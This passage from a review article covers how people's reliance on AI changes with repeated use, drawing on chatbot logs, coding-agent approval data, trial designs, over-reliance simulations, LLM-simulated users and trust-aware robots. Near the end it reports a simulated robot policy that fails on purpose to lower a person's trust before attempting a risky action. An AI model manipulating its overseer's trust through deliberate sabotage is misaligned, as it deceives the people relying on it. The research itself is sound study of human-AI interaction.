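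kinds of task = 0.645·n + 0.898

kinds of wording = 1.004·ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

After five conversations, the average person had tried about four kinds of task and two kinds of wording. After 20, they had tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four kinds of wording. Each person's successive messages also tended to become more alike. This tendency almost disappeared when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's conversations, so it was not just a result of collecting more messages from the same person.

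Early wording also predicted later wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the early conversations, because the association remained in a regression that gave each person their own baseline. But whether someone said "please" early on is fixed for each person, so the regression can't separate a habit formed in those conversations from politeness the person already had. If early experience forms habits, a model needs a rule whose effect is strongest at the start, but if people were different to begin with, it needs only a different starting value for each person.

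People's habits can change when the AI does. Zhu and colleagues identified 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their wording differed more between their last few conversations with GPT-3.5 and their first few with GPT-4 than it had within those last few GPT-3.5 conversations. If reliance changes in the same way, that is another reason to shrink the counts in a Beta-count rule when the developer replaces the model.

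WildChat data should be treated with caution because people are identified only by an anonymised internet address, so someone who uses two networks is counted as two users, and people who share a network can be counted as one. The dataset also over-represents heavy and technical users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that programming and creative writing made up 36% of conversations even among its least active users, compared with 9% among the least active users of Bing Copilot. Some messages came from automated scripts, whose fixed templates would look like very stable habits, although the worst of this came after the period that Zhu and colleagues studied.

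Both studies record what people asked for and how they phrased it. Modelling reliance also requires knowing whether people accepted the answers, including the wrong ones, and neither study recorded that. Over six months, someone could go from checking every answer to checking none without changing how they word their requests.

Repeated surveys can also measure what people think of the AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. A model in which dependence grows only because people like AI more would not predict this. People may keep depending on AI out of habit after their feelings about it have faded. However, self-ratings can't show whether people had become more likely to follow bad advice.

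### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Usage logs from AI coding agents come closer to measuring reliance, because they show what people let the agent do. In the Anthropic figures mentioned at the start, experienced users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval about twice as often as new users, and also interrupted it more.

Anthropic plotted these figures by the number of sessions each user had completed and included everyone who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so the group of users changes along the curve. The experienced end contains only people who reached 750 sessions within five months, or about five a day. Suppose a fifth of new users approve everything in 40% of their sessions from the first day, and the rest do so in 15%. The average for new users is then 20%. If only the first group reaches 750 sessions, the average doubles to 40% even though nobody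 has changed their behaviour. The real users probably did change, but the curve can't show how much.

Approval could also rise without a change in anyone's trust. Claude Code originally asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise may come from people discovering the setting that changes this default. The agent also improved. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

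In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the rate stayed steady over eight months. A steady influx of beginners could hide a rise among experienced users, so this result is compatible with Anthropic's. Over the same period, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code that users saved rose from under 20% to over 50%.

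In the same collection, code saved in those sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. Users may have checked less carefully when the agent did everything, but they may also have given it different kinds of projects. They still objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of their requests, however much of the code it wrote.

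Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers over seven months. Each had reviewed at least ten pieces of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Newcomers cannot explain this rise, because the same people appear in both halves. A few prolific reviewers do not fully account for it either, since the rate still rises by 6.1 points when every reviewer has equal weight.

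The paper's headline figure of 14.5 points is larger, but it compares only the first and last tenths of the reviews. The average of the first five tenths differs from the average of the last five by 7.4 points, close to the figure from the two halves.

About half the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Most of this apparent variety could be chance, because the records are short. The typical reviewer made 17 reviews, or about eight in each half. If that reviewer always had a one-in-three chance of approving, luck alone would produce shifts between halves with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, close to the observed 25.

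Yu, Jia and colleagues argue that reviewers had stopped looking closely. Comments per review fell by 22%, and reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to comment on when they are happy with the code, so this link would appear even if they all read just as carefully as before. The change does seem specific to AI, because in the same projects approval of code by human authors fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, while approval of agents' code rose.

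The study didn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, so we can't tell whether the reviewers were relying on the agents too much. If the code had improved, approving more of it and checking it less would be sensible, as it was for the bookkeeper whose assistant kept getting train tickets right.

A controlled test can settle this by planting known errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such test as part of the case for its automatic checks. Paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests for approval. The automatic checks have since replaced manual approval as the default for many users, so later logs will show a jump in actions run without manual approval that is not due to learning.

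### Four effects of repeated use

Randomised trials can show how an AI affects people's decisions, but most don't test whether the effect changes with use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published since 2023. In all of them, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after it was removed. The count of 51 is approximate, because an AI tool found and first classified the trials, and a researcher who checked the results had to correct this classification for 36 of them.

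Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing people who face the same decision with different histories:

immediate effect = result with the AI for the first time − result without ever having it

habituation effect = result with the AI after always having it − result with it for the first time

global effect = result with the AI after always having it − result without ever having it

skilling effect = result when the AI is removed after always having it − result without ever having it

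The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, so it can be zero even when the AI has changed many of people's decisions. Suppose doctors answering yes-or-no questions alone are right 80% of the time, as is their AI, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The doctors would disagree with the AI in 32 of every 100 cases, and each side would be right in 16 of those.

At first the doctors weigh the AI's advice carefully. They follow it in 11 of the 16 disagreements where it is right and in 5 of the 16 where it is wrong, so their accuracy rises to 86%. After many cases they accept all its advice, so they are right exactly as often as the AI. Suppose they have also lost some skill by then and would be right only 76% of the time without the AI.

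| Doctor's history | Decisions that match the AI's advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 68% | 80% |
| Has the AI for the first time | 84% | 86% |
| Has always had the AI | 100% | 80% |
| Always had the AI, now removed | 66% | 76% |

The immediate effect is +6 points and the habituation effect is −6, so the global effect is zero. The AI helped until the doctors stopped questioning it, but a trial that compared doctors who always had the AI with doctors who never did would show no difference. Training doctors to keep questioning the AI might preserve the gain. The skilling effect is −4 points.

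The middle column is needed to tell why the benefit disappeared. Doctors who had become annoyed with the AI and ignored it would also have ended up at 80% in the right-hand column, but they would have matched its advice in only 68% of cases. Researchers can record matching rates even for doctors who don't see the advice, by running the AI in the background and saving its recommendations. The difference in matching rates between doctors who see the advice and those who don't then measures reliance, without anyone having to give a first answer.

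The immediate effect can also change during a trial, for example because doctors improve with practice or the patients become sicker. Wang and Baiocchi separate this from habituation with a simple identity:

change in global effect = change in immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose the global effect falls from +6 points at the first case to +1 at the hundredth, and doctors who first receive the AI at the hundredth case gain 3 points. The immediate effect has then fallen by 3 points, and the habituation effect is −2. Repeated use would account for only 2 of the 5 points of decline, so an update rule fitted to the whole decline would overestimate how much the doctors had changed their behaviour towards the AI.

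### A trial with staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, a trial needs people with each of the four histories at the same moment. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. With four cases per doctor, it has eight groups:

| Group | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
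|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start at case 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start at case 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start at case 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop at case 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop at case 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop at case 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

At case 3, the group that has just started using the AI shows what happens on first use, and the group that has just stopped shows what happens on removal. Doctors who have had the AI throughout include the "always" group and those who will stop at case 4, while those who have never had it include the "never" group and those who will start at case 4. Comparing these four sets of doctors gives all four effects for that case. Hospitals already use ordinary stepped wedge trials, in which groups start a treatment at different times. The second wedge, of people who stop, makes it possible to measure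 the skilling effect.

The most common design in the review, used in 124 trials, gave one group the AI throughout and the other group no AI. It estimates the global effect efficiently but not the other three effects. Another 52 trials randomised AI access for each decision, so the same person had the AI for some cases and not others. This design can misestimate even the global effect, because nobody in the trial gets used to having the AI all the time.

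Wang and Baiocchi show this with a model in which people agree with the AI more as they see more of it. Past exposure S runs from 0 to 1 and follows exponential smoothing, with Z equal to 1 if the person had the AI for a case and 0 if not:

S' = ρ·S + (1 − ρ)·Z

chance of agreeing with the AI when its advice is visible = q₀ + b + c·S

Here q₀ is the chance of agreeing without seeing the advice, b is the immediate increase, and c is the further increase after full exposure. Suppose b is 0.1, c is 0.2, and the AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. People who always have the AI eventually agree with it 30 percentage points more often than they would without it. Each additional point of agreement adds 0.9 points of right answers and removes 0.1, so their accuracy rises by 24 points. In a trial that shows the AI on a random half of cases, S settles around 0.5 and agreement rises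 by only 20 points. The measured gain in accuracy would be 16 points, a third less than the long-run benefit.

The new design avoids this error but leaves few people in each of its many groups. In simulations of this model, it needed at least about 175 people to be more accurate overall than randomising each decision when c was 0.2, and about 3,700 when c was 0.05. The median trial in the review had 89 people. For most researchers, the full design makes sense only if they expect behaviour to change a lot, and a smaller trial with only a few starting and stopping times may be more realistic.

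The design also depends on the assumptions that the AI stays the same throughout and that participants don't influence one another. Both assumptions are a poor fit for a chatbot that its developer updates every few months and that colleagues discuss with each other.

### Skill after the AI is withdrawn

A person's own ability affects how much they should rely on an AI, so a model of reliance over months also has to allow for changes in that ability. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) brings together studies that tested people without AI after they had used it, and the results are mixed.

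In a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did much better on mathematics practice problems but worse on a later exam without it. A version designed as a tutor raised practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The drop in exam scores with unrestricted access is uncertain because its statistical significance depends on how the analysis accounts for the small number of groups. By contrast, Lira and colleagues found that people who had practised writing with AI later wrote better on their own.

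People can also learn to repeat an AI's mistakes. Vicente and colleagues gave medical trainees advice from an AI with a systematic bias, and the trainees made the same errors when they later worked without it. They were slightly more accurate on the kinds of case where the AI had been right. Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found fewer precancerous growths after they had begun to use it routinely than before. That study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed.

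People may perform worse when the AI is removed even if they haven't lost any skill. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, they may be missing a useful tool, as an accountant would without a spreadsheet. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes a related problem in a study that recruited 59 computer science students. Those who used coding agents were productive at first but understood their programs less well, which made the programs harder to extend. A short study like this can show that students understand a particular program less well, but not that they have become worse programmers.

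Comparing people with their own earlier scores can also mislead. Suppose trainees who use an AI for six months improve from 70% to 75% when tested without it, while trainees who never use it improve from 70% to 80%. A before-and-after comparison shows that the AI users gained 5 points, but the skilling effect is −5 points because they gained 5 points less than the trainees who never used the AI.

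Such a loss of skill changes when it makes sense to rely on the assistant. Suppose a bookkeeper is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions, the assistant is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the bookkeeper is right 59% of the time and should usually keep their own answer. If the bookkeeper's accuracy falls to 75% after a year of letting the assistant do the work, the assistant is right in 57% of disagreements. The bookkeeper is now justified in relying on it more, but the accuracy of the final answers has fallen from 85% to 80%.

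Gao and Lee's model can partly represent this, because it assumes that people prefer automation more as they lose confidence in their own skill. However, confidence may not fall when skill does. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help improved people's logical reasoning but left them poor at judging their own performance. The bookkeeper might therefore stay overconfident and keep overruling the assistant. A model covering months of use needs results from occasional tests without the AI to keep its estimate of skill up to date.

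## Simulated users and simulated populations

Field trials can take months, and researchers usually design them on the assumption that participants do not influence one another. Simulations avoid both problems because a researcher writes rules for how each user behaves, and a computer can run those rules for thousands of connected users over any length of simulated time.

A simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for people. In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) simulated 24,000 drivers who each made 1,000 decisions with an automated driving assistant. They set the drivers' average learning rate to 0.30 after errors and 0.10 after successes. Their finding that trust fell three times faster after errors than it rose after successes therefore reflects this assumption, although they report it as confirming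 asymmetric updating. They also report that full explanations of the AI's advice reduced the gap between trust and the AI's reliability by 42.5%. The simulated drivers couldn't read explanations, so the researchers must have specified the effect of explanations themselves. Simulating 24 million decisions makes these results very precise, but it doesn't make them evidence about real drivers.

### Solving, accepting or checking

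Simulations are more informative when the rules don't directly specify the outcome. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026; not the Biswas who led the multi-task experiment) simulated 400 people who could watch one another use an AI. At each of 100 steps, every simulated person, or agent, gets a task and either solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks the answer.

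Each agent keeps three counts, for right, partly right and wrong answers, much as in the Beta-count rule. An agent who checks an answer learns its true quality and adds to the matching count. An agent who accepts an answer unchecked adds a smaller amount and tends to record the answer as better than it was. The agent's trust is the score it expects an answer from the AI to get, with half a mark for a partly right answer.

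The agent then compares three values:

value of solving alone = p − effort

value of accepting = trust − cost of asking

value of checking = P(right) + P(partly right)·(1 + m)/2 + P(wrong)·e·p − cost of asking − cost of checking

Here p is the agent's chance of solving the task alone, m is the chance of completing a partly right answer while checking it, and e is the chance of spotting a wrong answer. An agent who spots a wrong answer falls back on its own work, which is why e is multiplied by p. The values then determine how likely each action is:

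P(action) = exp(θ × value of that action) / sum of exp(θ × value) for all three actions

The parameter θ sets how reliably agents choose the best option. Biswas mostly uses θ = 10.

Suppose a bookkeeper thinks the AI's answer has an 80% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being partly right and a 10% chance of being wrong, so trust is 0.85. The bookkeeper has a 70% chance of solving the task alone, which takes an effort of 0.1. Asking the AI lowers the payoff by 0.05, checking lowers it by another 0.15, m is 0.6 and e is 0.7. Solving alone is then worth 0.60, accepting 0.80 and checking 0.73. With θ = 10, the bookkeeper accepts the answer 61% of the time, checks it 30% of the time and works alone 8% of the time.

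Biswas measures over-reliance by giving 1 point for accepting a wrong answer unchecked and half a point for accepting a partly right one, averaged over all tasks. Without peer influence, the score was 0.03 for a good AI on easy tasks and 0.28 for a poor AI on hard ones. Even the best choice can score above zero. If the bookkeeper's probabilities were exactly right and accepting were the best choice, always accepting would score 0.15.

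### Peers who share experience and peers who set an example

Biswas distinguishes two kinds of peer influence. Agents can learn about the AI from one another's experience, or they can find it more acceptable to skip checks because others do.

Sharing experience brought agents' trust closer together but hardly changed average over-reliance, because agents can move towards the group's average without changing it. For example, if three colleagues with trust levels of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 each move halfway towards their average, they end up at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which halves the spread but leaves the average at 0.6. In the simulation with a poor AI and hard tasks, over-reliance was 0.30 or 0.31 whether connections were random or concentrated among a few agents.

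Well-connected agents mattered more when agents passed on opinions instead of experience. If the best-connected agents started out distrustful, average trust fell from 0.53 to 0.46 and over-reliance from 0.30 to 0.27. If they started out trusting, average trust rose only to 0.55.

The example set by peers had a much larger effect. Biswas added a bonus to the value of accepting an answer unchecked, equal to s times the share of an agent's peers who had done so at the previous step. If s is 0.3 and 60% of the bookkeeper's colleagues skip checks, the value of accepting rises from 0.80 to 0.98. The bookkeeper then accepts 91% of answers unchecked and checks 7%, although their trust in the AI has not changed. As s rose from 0 to 0.6 in the simulation, the share of tasks on which agents checked the answer fell from 29% to 0.2%, and over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

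### The tipping condition

Biswas also analysed a simplified version to find out whether checking could collapse suddenly. In this version everyone is identical and has two options, using the AI unchecked or being careful. Being careful has a fixed advantage, c, while the bonus for using the AI unchecked is s times u, the share of people who do so. A stable population must satisfy

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(s·u − c)))

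The right-hand side is the share of people who would skip checks if they saw a share u of others doing it. Plotted against u, it is an S-shaped curve with a maximum slope of θs/4. If θs is no more than 4, an extra percentage point of unchecked use leads to at most one further point, and the population can settle at only one level. If θs is above 4 and c is within a certain range, the population can settle at either of two levels, one low and one high.

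With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6 and the range for c is about 0.26 to 0.34. At c = 0.30, unchecked use can settle at either 7% or 93%. Suppose it is at 7%, and a busy month lowers c, the advantage of being careful, to 0.25. The low level no longer exists, so unchecked use jumps to 96%. When the busy month ends and c returns to 0.30, unchecked use falls only to 93%. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

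The full simulation showed no hysteresis. Checking declined smoothly as s increased, and populations that started with low trust ended up in the same state as those that started with high trust. This was true even at θ = 30, where θs reached 18. Biswas attributes the difference to variation between agents, chance events in a finite population, and changes in the advantage of being careful as agents learn.

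Variation between people can be enough by itself. Suppose a third of people have a c of 0.1, a third 0.3 and a third 0.5, so the average is still 0.30. The table shows what happens if the busy month lowers everyone's c by 0.05.

| | Unchecked use, identical people | Unchecked use, varied people |
|---|---|---|
| Before the busy month | 7% | 50% |
| During it | 96% | 86% |
| After it | 93% | 50% |

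Among identical people, an extra percentage point of unchecked use can lead to as much as 1.5 further points, so an increase can keep growing. The figure is at most 0.92 when people vary, because at any moment many of them are so careful or so relaxed that their colleagues' behaviour makes little difference. The busy month still has a large effect on this varied group, but the effect fades when the month is over.

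A modeller who treated these differences as noise around an average person would therefore reach the wrong conclusion, and might recommend drastic action to undo a change that would have reversed on its own. A smaller spread would not prevent the trap, because in Biswas's analysis variation only raises the value that θs must exceed, and a sudden collapse remains possible if peer influence is strong enough.

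### Which remedies work in the simulation

Biswas compared three remedies in a population with a poor AI, hard tasks and s = 0.3. Without a remedy, agents checked the answer on 4% of tasks. Making checking easier raised this to 12%, weakening the influence of unchecked use by 40% raised it to 17%, and letting agents see when their peers checked raised it to 100%.

The last comparison is uneven because Biswas gave visible checking a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of visible unchecked use. At lower strengths, the recovery was partial. The ranking also depends on the assumption that people copy their colleagues' checking habits, which Biswas did not test on people. Biswas compared the model with known patterns, such as people losing trust in a poor AI when they see its errors, but only compared the direction of the effects, not their size. Biswas suggests estimating s from records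 of how often people check AI answers after seeing what their peers do.

### Language models in place of users

Other researchers replace the equations with a language model and instruct it to act as a user. The simulated user can read an assistant's actual answers, so the researcher doesn't have to reduce them to right or wrong. But the assumptions about behaviour are hidden inside the model, so researchers can check them only by comparing simulated users with real ones. They can compare average behaviour, the spread between people, or how each person changes over time.

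Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated users reproduce people's average rates of reliance. They used an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose between relying on the answer and looking it up themselves. The experiment gave 15 average rates of reliance, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of certainty.

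People relied on 83% to 90% of the answers that sounded certain and 6% to 15% of those that sounded unsure. Mistral Small, the most accurate simulator in Wang and Hu's main test, relied on 33% to 53% of the certain-sounding answers and 7% to 15% of the unsure ones. Certainty increased its reliance, but by less than half as much as it did for people. Its reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average, compared with an estimated 2.5 points if researchers repeated the experiment with new people.

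Mistral Small was also poor at predicting differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law. Its average error was 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given 4.6. Describing different kinds of user to another model, Phi 3.5, nearly halved the error in its rates but increased the error in its predicted differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2 points. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so more capable ones may do better. The published data contain no individual choices, so the test could not cover how much people vary.

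More recent models have a different problem. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) takes real chatbot conversations from WildChat in which the assistant challenged or endorsed something the user had said, and compares the user's next message with one written by a simulator. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna, acting as the simulator, objected after 27.1% of each. Luna also often restated its request after a challenge. If all of these restatements counted as objections, Luna would respond to being challenged about as strongly as real users do.

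Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After challenges, it objected 21% of the time when another language model judged the assistant's position to be right and 49% when that model judged it to be wrong, while real users objected 19% and 24% of the time. With a different judge, the gap was wider for real users (14% and 27%) but still narrower than Luna's (25% and 50%). A simulated user who notices so many mistakes would probably make over-reliance look rarer than it is, although objecting to an answer is not the same as refusing to rely on it.

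These results vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 objected after 43% of challenges and 24% of endorsements, so it distinguished between them at least as much as real users did, but it objected more than twice as often. A simulator can therefore accurately predict the effect of a change in the assistant but not the overall rate of objections, or the reverse.

Errors of this kind can mislead developers who test a product on simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents completed tasks with simulated users and with real users in the United States. On tasks where the agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with 31% of real users. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded 39% of the time with real users.

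### The spread between people

Simulated users also tend to be too alike. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with 3,431 participants in 12 first-click tests, which show people a picture of a web page or app and ask where they would click first to complete a task. When the model simulated a whole group of participants at once, its most popular choice matched the real one in 71% of the 45 tasks, but the distribution of clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53% of tasks. Simulated groups chose an average of 5.4 different places per task, compared with 9.0 for real people.

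Simulating participants one at a time made the lack of variety much worse. The average number of places clicked fell to 1.2, so nearly every simulated person clicked on the same thing, even though each had a different profile. When simulating groups, GPT-5.2 spread its clicks somewhat more widely than GPT-4.1, but its choices were no closer to people's. Kuric and colleagues work for a company that runs a platform for this kind of research, so they have an interest in the result, but the lack of variety is too extreme to depend on interpretation.

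The same fault would be serious in a study of reliance. If 60% of users would accept a certain wrong answer, a simulator that always gave the most common response would predict that everyone would accept it. It would overestimate the harm the answer would do, even though it predicted the typical user's response correctly.

Simulators can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four language models answer survey questions as people of a given age, sex, education and so on. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but as much as 67% among simulated ones. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a table of what similar people usually say. The survey measured attitudes rather than reliance on AI, but simulated "novices" and "AI experts" could easily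 differ too much in the same way. In the studies of real users, such traits predicted reliance only weakly.

One way to get a realistic spread is to fit the descriptions to human data. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) described each simulated person by a type vector, a list of traits each scored from 1 to 5. A person might score 2 for altruism and 4 for risk aversion. The researchers gave these descriptions to GPT-4.1, had it play economic games, and selected the mixture of types whose choices best matched those of real players. The human data covered 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles, such as investing money with a stranger.

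Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to reproduce most of the variety in each role. With five levels each, they give 125 possible types. Without traits, the model mostly chose one or two options. This is good evidence that type vectors can reproduce the variation between people, at least when the researcher already has human data to fit them to.

Jackson and colleagues then tried to match individuals, using 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. They found the type that best fit each person's decisions in all but one of the games and used it to predict the remaining one. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model that also had data on how other people played the remaining game. Using a random person's decision as the prediction gave an error 1.43 times that of the model.

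The figure of 1.11 uses whichever number of traits worked best for each game, which favours the method. The main comparison also omits a simple alternative, which is to predict the middle choice for everyone. If people's choices followed a bell curve, using a random person's decision as the prediction would give about 1.41 times the error of using the middle choice. The middle choice would then score about 1.01, better than the type vectors, although it requires data from the game in question and they don't. Much of the type vectors' accuracy could therefore come from GPT-4.1's knowledge of how people usually play, and little from the individual's type. Giving everyone the same type would show how much the individual types add.

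The trait names may not mean much either. Even irrelevant traits, such as how much milk someone takes in their coffee, improved the match to individuals at first, because they made the model's choices more varied. The games also involve trust in other people rather than in AI, so researchers would have to fit the types to decisions about AI advice to find out whether "trust: 4 out of 5" describes anyone's reliance on AI.

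### Change within a person

A model trained on people's actual choices might simulate learning better than one that only follows a description. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) puts the training data at over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. *Centaur* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports that the model predicted new participants' choices better than specialised models in almost every experiment.

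Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur could also produce realistic behaviour on its own. In one task, a learner's good option turned bad, as in the case that Wilson and Collins retell. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. When given the learner's earlier choices, Centaur predicted the next one better than the original Llama model did. When it continued from its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The choices that the original Llama model generated were closer to the learner's behaviour.

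The learner in this task was itself a simulation that followed an error-correcting rule, but Centaur also failed to behave like people in a task with human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. The paper *Centaur* had reported that the model's simulated runs matched the spread of people's behaviour in the same task, so whether the model behaves like people seems to depend on which aspect of behaviour researchers measure.

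A simulated user with Centaur's weakness might keep accepting an assistant's answers after an update made them worse, and a developer could mistake this for evidence that real users over-rely on the assistant.

Simulated data may still be useful for developing theories. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories built from Centaur's simulated choices can generalise to people, based on ten human experiments not used to build them. But the test compared how often people chose each option in a pair with how often the theories predicted they would, so it provides little evidence about how individuals learn.

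Simulated people can also be inconsistent over time. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had language models play characters who decided how much money to entrust to a partner. They also had the models forecast the characters' decisions, and the forecasts tended to be less accurate the further ahead they were made. Researchers who want to know how a simulated user's reliance will change therefore have to run the whole simulation rather than ask the model for a forecast.

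None of these studies tests whether a simulated user's reliance changes realistically as an AI succeeds and fails. Li and Steyvers's experiment provides data for such a test, because some people learned that an AI's confidence scores were reversed and others never did. A good simulator, given only its own earlier answers, would produce both groups in the right proportions, and its learners would improve at a realistic speed over the 50 trials.

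## Assistants that adjust to a model of their user

An assistant that adjusts to its user uses a behavioural model to decide how to act. A more realistic model can predict the user's behaviour better, but it benefits the user only if it leads the assistant to act differently than a simpler model would.

Such an assistant repeatedly observes what the user does, estimates something hidden such as trust or skill, and chooses what to show or do next. For example, it might notice that the bookkeeper has stopped opening receipts, infer that the bookkeeper trusts it too much on refunds, and mark the next refund as doubtful. If the bookkeeper then checks that refund, the assistant revises its estimate.

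To test whether an assistant's model of its user improves results, researchers need a control assistant that adapts by a fixed rule. Most experiments leave this control out. Suppose bookkeepers get 80% of difficult entries right with an assistant that never adapts, 86% with one that marks a refund as doubtful after every ten unchecked entries, and 87% with one that fits a model to each person. Researchers who compared only the first and last would attribute all 7 points of improvement to the model, although the fixed rule achieves 6 of them without one.

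### Planning around a hidden state

Many adaptive assistants use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means the assistant can't see everything that matters. It sees whether the bookkeeper checked an entry, but can only estimate how likely each level of trust is. "Markov" means the next situation depends only on the present one and the current action, so the estimate of trust has to sum up the whole history. "Decision process" means each action earns a reward and may change the situation, and the assistant tries to choose actions that maximise the expected total reward over many steps.

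An action can therefore be worth taking for what it reveals or changes. Asking the bookkeeper to confirm an easy entry has no immediate benefit, but the answer shows how closely they are reading. The hidden-state models fitted to individuals can supply the POMDP's probabilities, and the POMDP adds the choice of action.

### A robot that clears a table

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. A robot cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person could step in and take any object the robot reached for. The team earned 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost no points for a dropped bottle, 4 for a dropped can and 9 for a broken glass. If the person stepped in, the team earned nothing for that object.

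The robot's model of trust was linear:

new trust = α × old trust + β + noise

with separate values of α and β for each outcome, such as a success with a bottle. A second equation converted trust into b, the person's belief that the robot would succeed with a particular object. The chance that the person let the robot continue was then

1 / (1 + exp(−(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)))

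If b rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the chance that people let the robot take the glass rises from 35% to 86%, while the chance for a bottle rises only from 67% to 71%. The robot should therefore start with the bottles, which people will mostly let it take anyway, and leave the glass until they trust it more.

Chen and colleagues estimated these equations using data from 222 people, then compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. Among 201 people who watched videos of the robot online, the trust-aware robot earned significantly more points. People stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With 20 people and a real robot, the reductions were 100% for the can and 71% for the glass.

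The model changed what the robot did even though the evidence for it was weak. Letting people's behaviour depend on trust improved the log-likelihood by only 3.0 and added at least three parameters, so the two versions would score about equally on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The linear rule also had no term for timing, although early successes raised trust more than later ones. Part of that difference could be because trust had less room to rise later.

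Because the robot never failed in these experiments, always taking the bottles, then the can, then the glass might have worked just as well. Chen and colleagues did not test such a fixed order, so their results show the value of taking trust into account but not of estimating each person's trust.

Estimating trust should matter more when the robot can fail. In a simulation where the robot broke the glass 90% of the time, letting it try lost 7.8 points on average. The robot first reached for the can to see whether the person would step in. If they didn't, it inferred that their trust was high and dropped bottles on purpose to lower it before reaching for the glass. This policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. Nobody tested the deliberate failures on people.

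### Learning how willing a user is to comply

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) developed a robot that starts with no data about its user. The user steers it towards a goal across a frozen lake, drawn as an eight-by-eight grid. The user and the robot can both see some of the slippery squares, and both make mistakes about them. The robot can carry out the user's move, block it or make a different one, with or without an explanation.

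The robot estimates how likely the user is to comply when it intervenes. It counts the user's responses, much as the Beta-count rule counts the AI's successes. Before each move, the robot simulates 100 possible continuations of the game and picks the action with the best expected score.

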